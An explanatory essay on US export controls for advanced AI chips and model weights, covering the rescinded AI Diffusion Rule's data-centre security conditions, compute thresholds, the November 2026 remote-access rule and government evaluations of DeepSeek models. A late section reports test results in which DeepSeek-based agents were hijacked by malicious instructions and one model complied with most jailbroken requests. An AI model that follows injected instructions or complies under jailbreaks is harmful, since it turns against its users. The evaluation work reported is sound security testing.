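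Three months later, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS was much more specific in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS wanted to control advanced AI because it could help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction or could support cyberattacks. But AI could also bring large benefits in the hands of "validated entities operating under secure conditions", and the rule tried to define those conditions.

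It divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could get chips fairly freely. China and other countries under US arms embargoes, along with Macau, remained largely shut out. Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, faced limits on how many chips they could import.

The rule also created what National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) calls the first export controls on AI models. The controls applied to the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights. BIS also exempted any unpublished model less powerful than the best published one, much as the EU's code of practice does.

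Data-centre operators could apply for two kinds of approval. JD Supra explains that companies based in the United States or the allied countries could get universal approval, which let them build in most of the world. Companies based elsewhere, except in the embargoed countries, could get approval for one country at a time.

Universal approval came with limits on where a company could put its computing power. An American company with the equivalent of a million advanced chips had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put no more than 250,000 outside the allied group, and no more than 70,000 in any one country outside the group.

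### What an approved data centre had to do

The security conditions turned much voluntary guidance into requirements. The table summarises the main conditions from BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

| Area | Condition | Whose guidance it used |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and networks | Meet SP 800-53 at the level of FedRAMP High, plus nine named controls | NIST and FedRAMP |
| Model weights and secret training methods | Rate them "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability under the standard FIPS 199 | NIST |
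| Proof | Get an accredited outside assessor to attest to compliance every year | FedRAMP |
| AI systems | Follow every best practice in a guide to deploying AI securely, and related cybersecurity goals | NSA and CISA |
| Buildings | Have no windows around the servers, and either roving guards or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response | Partly the Defense Department |
| Staff | Vet everyone with access, and run a programme to detect insiders | Partly CISA |
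| Shipping | Track chips in transit, and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days | BIS itself |

FedRAMP High is the strictest of the programme's usual baselines, with 410 controls and enhancements. BIS added nine more to cover what it thought the baseline lacked.

| Control in SP 800-53 | What it adds |
|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Access that depends on a person's role |
| AT-2(1) | Practical security exercises for staff |
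| CA-8(3) | Testers who try to break into the building |
| CM-7(4) | A list of programs that may not run |
| CM-11(2) | Limits on who may install software |
| IR-4(14) | A security operations centre |
| PE-3(3) | Guards at the entrances around the clock |
| PM-3 | A budget for security |
| PS-7 | Security rules for outside staff |

Some of these controls would have changed little. NIST's baseline for high-impact systems already includes PS-7. It also allows only listed programs to run, which is stricter than CM-7(4)'s list of forbidden programs. Testing the building's security makes more sense, because a data centre full of valuable chips is a target for burglary as well as hacking.

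None of the conditions drawn from NIST was specific to AI, because NIST had no AI overlay in January 2025. BIS took its AI measures from NSA and CISA, and required compliance with "all best practices" in the NSA guide. Turning advice into law this way is quick, but it makes an assessor's job harder, because the assessor has to pass or fail a company on measures that may only be suggestions.

BIS's own rule for protecting weights was more precise. Operators had to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used. They also had to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send data, and cap it at that rate. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

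For a one-terabyte model, that test sets a limit of about 5.5 gigabytes a day (1,000 ÷ 182). A service sending customers 200 gigabytes of answers a day would fail it and need the narrow interface, which is reasonable because BIS was asking for closer review, not a shutdown. The test's weakness is that BIS applied it to each connection separately, so a thief could take 5 gigabytes a day through each of ten connections and have the whole model in 20 days without any connection failing. The rule also didn't specify whether to assume the thief would compress the model first.

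The "high" rating for availability also seems poorly matched to the purpose of export controls, which is to keep model weights from the wrong people. Losing access to the weights for a day harms only the operator and its customers. High availability usually requires backups at a second site, and each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

### Withdrawn in 2025, repealed in 2026

No data centre ever had to meet these conditions. Most of the rule's duties were to start on 15 May 2025, and operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security requirements. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*.

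The department's announcement did not repeal the Diffusion Rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to review the department's action. On 12 May 2026 the GAO concluded that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the Diffusion Rule was therefore still legally in force, and that the government has five years to pursue violations. Exporters had to choose between complying with a rule the department had said it would not enforce and relying on that announcement.

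The data-centre conditions were still in the federal code in late August. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, noting in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the government had never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this removed the export classification for AI model weights. The repeal kept a few parts of the old framework, including the worldwide reach of a control on foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

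Broader rules on weapons and military users can still restrict an export of model weights. But a developer copying its best model to a data centre in a friendly country no longer faces a licence requirement written specifically for weights, or federal conditions on how the site must protect them. California's SB 53 would hold a large developer to whatever it had published about protecting unreleased weights. Any protection beyond that depends on the developer's own policy.

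### Why the 10^26 threshold stopped working

The weight control would have become outdated even if BIS had enforced it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The Diffusion Rule would have let Anthropic send the weights of models below that threshold abroad without a licence, even though some of them had advanced the frontier.

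The number of operations measures how much computation went into a model, and better methods produce more capability from the same computation. Suppose a regulator worries about a capability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to produce, and sets the limit at half that, 10^26. If methods then become ten times more efficient, a developer can produce the same capability with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit.

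Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a training compute limit of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models if used on its own, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on this limit had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10^25 for large developers, which matches the EU's threshold. McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the proposal isn't obviously self-serving. But it would only help temporarily, because another tenfold gain in efficiency would again let capable models fall below the limit.

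A regulator could measure the model instead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. This loss depends less directly on how much computing the developer used. But it doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do for an attacker. Tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what export officials care about, but they take longer and people will argue about the results.

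The disclosure also worried people who want countries to monitor large groups of chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, thought it was bad news for international agreements that rely on this, since smaller, unwatched groups might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models may well have exceeded 10^26 operations. Both points seem right. Controls on chips still slow a rival down, because developers need computing power for experiments and serving millions of users as well as the final training run. A fixed number of operations is a much weaker way to decide which weights need guarding.

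### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

The rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule concentrates on customers. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in Singapore or Malaysia. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes Megaspeed International, a company with an office in Singapore that is suspected of selling such access.

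Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule also covers companies they own elsewhere, such as a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and about 13 months to perform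 10^25. The limit makes it impractical to train the largest models while staying under it, but the safety margin shrinks as training methods improve.

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS counts linked data centres that share work together, so an operator can't avoid the control by splitting one large service into smaller ones. The control also applies if an operator changes its customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop serving them. Comments on the rule close on 19 January. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deals contestable.

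BIS separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Sales to subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporter reports them.

The Diffusion Rule specified how operators should protect a building and its network. BIS's summary of the new rule instead emphasises "robust due diligence" on customers and who owns them. That fits the Megaspeed case better, since guarding a data centre would not stop its operator from renting chips to the wrong company. But checking customers does not prevent theft from a data centre whose customers are all legitimate.

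SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, and that customers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). These are one firm's early estimates of the rule's impact, reported second-hand less than three weeks after it took effect. Some customers who delayed contracts may be waiting for a licence.

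### Conditions on chips for China and the Gulf

In January 2026 BIS began deciding case by case whether to license direct sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It had previously presumed that it would refuse these licences. The exporter has to certify that the sale won't cause shortages for American customers, and can't send China more than half the computing power it sells in the United States. The buyer has to show that it checks its customers and prevents unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.

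The laboratory test confirms that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows. It doesn't assess security, such as whether anyone could tamper with the chip or how well the buyer's data centre is protected. Testing in the United States also brings Taiwanese-made chips through American customs, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

In the Gulf, the administration negotiated company by company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't publish the detailed terms. An individual agreement can fit a site better than a general rule, and officials can revise it quickly. But outsiders can't compare unpublished terms with the published conditions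 they replaced, and a competitor in another country doesn't know how to get the same treatment.

Ownership checks remain incomplete elsewhere in the export control system. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to extend its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

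### Selling American AI with security included

The government also wants to sell more AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump created the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of American companies that offer foreign buyers a complete package. The package must contain five things:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
- data systems
- AI models
- measures to secure the models and systems
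- applications for uses such as health care or farming

The companies must therefore include security in what they sell, and they must still obey export controls. But the president's order doesn't name a security standard. One group could offer independent tests and a system built to FedRAMP High, while another offered a password policy and a support phone number, and both could claim to have included security. The Commerce Department could settle what counts as security when it chooses which packages to support.

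NIST may soon have a more suitable document for the purpose. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) examines threats to purpose-built AI data centres and the gaps in existing protections. The draft, SP 800-239, builds on NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, and its comment period closed in September. Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, expects the finished guidance to be used in procurement and contracts, as SP 800-53 was. If BIS wanted to set security conditions again, it would also have guidance designed for AI data centres.

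Congress has considered two further measures. One, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. A chip could do this by answering a coded message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the answer within 4 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy. Verification would make smuggling harder, but it wouldn't stop someone in another country from renting a chip that stays in its licensed location.

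The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would give BIS explicit power over remote access to chips, including rented access. The November rule covers such access indirectly, by regulating the chips themselves. If Congress gave BIS that explicit power, a company would find it harder to challenge the rule in court. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

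### NIST's evaluations of Chinese models

Chip controls can slow Chinese developers, but several of them publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The US government has responded partly by testing those models and publishing the results. In its AI Action Plan, the White House assigned this work to CAISI and asked it to look for security flaws and Chinese government influence.

CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The testers downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on their own computers.

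| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Hijacking of agents | Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as the US models, on average |
| Jailbreaking | With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, and the US models with 8% |
| Software and hacking tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
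| Cost | One US model cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading ones as the US models |

The hijacking result is the most useful to a business. It would give the online shop's developer a good reason to choose one of the US models for the refund agent. But "12 times as often" is a ratio, and the developer also needs to know how often each kind of agent fails. If a US model failed 1% of the time, the DeepSeek model would fail 12% of the time, which a shop with a $50 refund limit might tolerate. If the US model failed 5% of the time, the DeepSeek model would fail 60% of the time. The ratio also depends on which attacks the testers used.

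Running the weights locally was a sound choice because it kept the tests under CAISI's control. As a result, the tests don't cover the risk of sending private data to DeepSeek's own service in China. A company that downloads the model avoids that risk but still gets a model that is easy to hijack.

The centre later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it too trailed the leading US models. In May 2026 the centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

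There are good reasons to see the evaluations as trade promotion. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first one as evidence that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His department also runs the program to export American AI. Testing for Chinese government narratives doesn't detect American bias, which a buyer in Brazil might also want to know about. The evaluations also compare prices, which is reasonable but doesn't measure security.

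The security results should still be taken seriously. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the tests, and a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to come from small choices in test design. CAISI also deserves credit for publishing its finding on V4 Pro's price, which purely promotional material would have left out. The evaluations seem to be genuine measurements that the government selected and announced for commercial reasons. A buyer should use the measurements, ignore the press release, and look for similar tests of the American product. Such tests have become harder to find since CAISI stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems.

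### Whether security conditions make exports safer

The Diffusion Rule's conditions never applied, so they have no record of preventing theft and have to be judged by what they would have required. An outside assessor, a cap on outgoing data and a test of the building's defences are sensible protections for any site that holds a leading model, and a company that wanted access to foreign markets would have had a strong reason to pay for them. Unlike most US security law, export controls can also reach foreign operators.

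The conditions would probably have improved security most at weaker data centres. Their effect on the most serious attackers is less certain, because BIS, unlike RAND in its security levels, didn't define which attackers a site had to stop. A company can meet every control in a FedRAMP baseline and still be breached by a determined state agency.

The main objection is that such rules burden allies and help rivals. Morrison Foerster attributes the withdrawal partly to protests from industry and US partners. The Commerce Department said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. A Polish buyer that couldn't get enough American chips might turn to a Chinese supplier, and would then not be subject to any American security conditions.

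This argument is much stronger against the limits on chip numbers than against the security requirements. Poland had more reason to resent a quota that Germany didn't face than a rule that a data centre holding an American company's model weights must check who enters the building. The Trump administration withdrew both, although it could have dropped the quotas and kept the security requirements.

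A fairer complaint about the security requirements is that they cost small operators proportionally more. Suppose compliance costs an operator $5 million a year and each chip costs $30,000. The annual cost would be about 0.3% of the price of the chips at a site with 50,000 chips, but a third at a site with 500. Large American cloud companies, many of which already have FedRAMP approval, would have paid this easily, while a small operator in Kenya might have given up. BIS could reduce the problem by requiring the full set of conditions only at sites that hold valuable model weights, and just customer checks everywhere else.

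Such conditions can't control openly published weights. BIS accepted this in 2025 by exempting "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" from the data-centre requirements. An American rule can't recall a model that Moonshot has put on the internet, and guarding an equally capable American model does little good when anyone can download the Chinese one. The conditions are worth imposing only on models clearly ahead of the best published ones. If V4 Pro really was eight months behind, many models would have needed that protection for less than a year, although a model unusually capable at hacking or biology could need it for longer.
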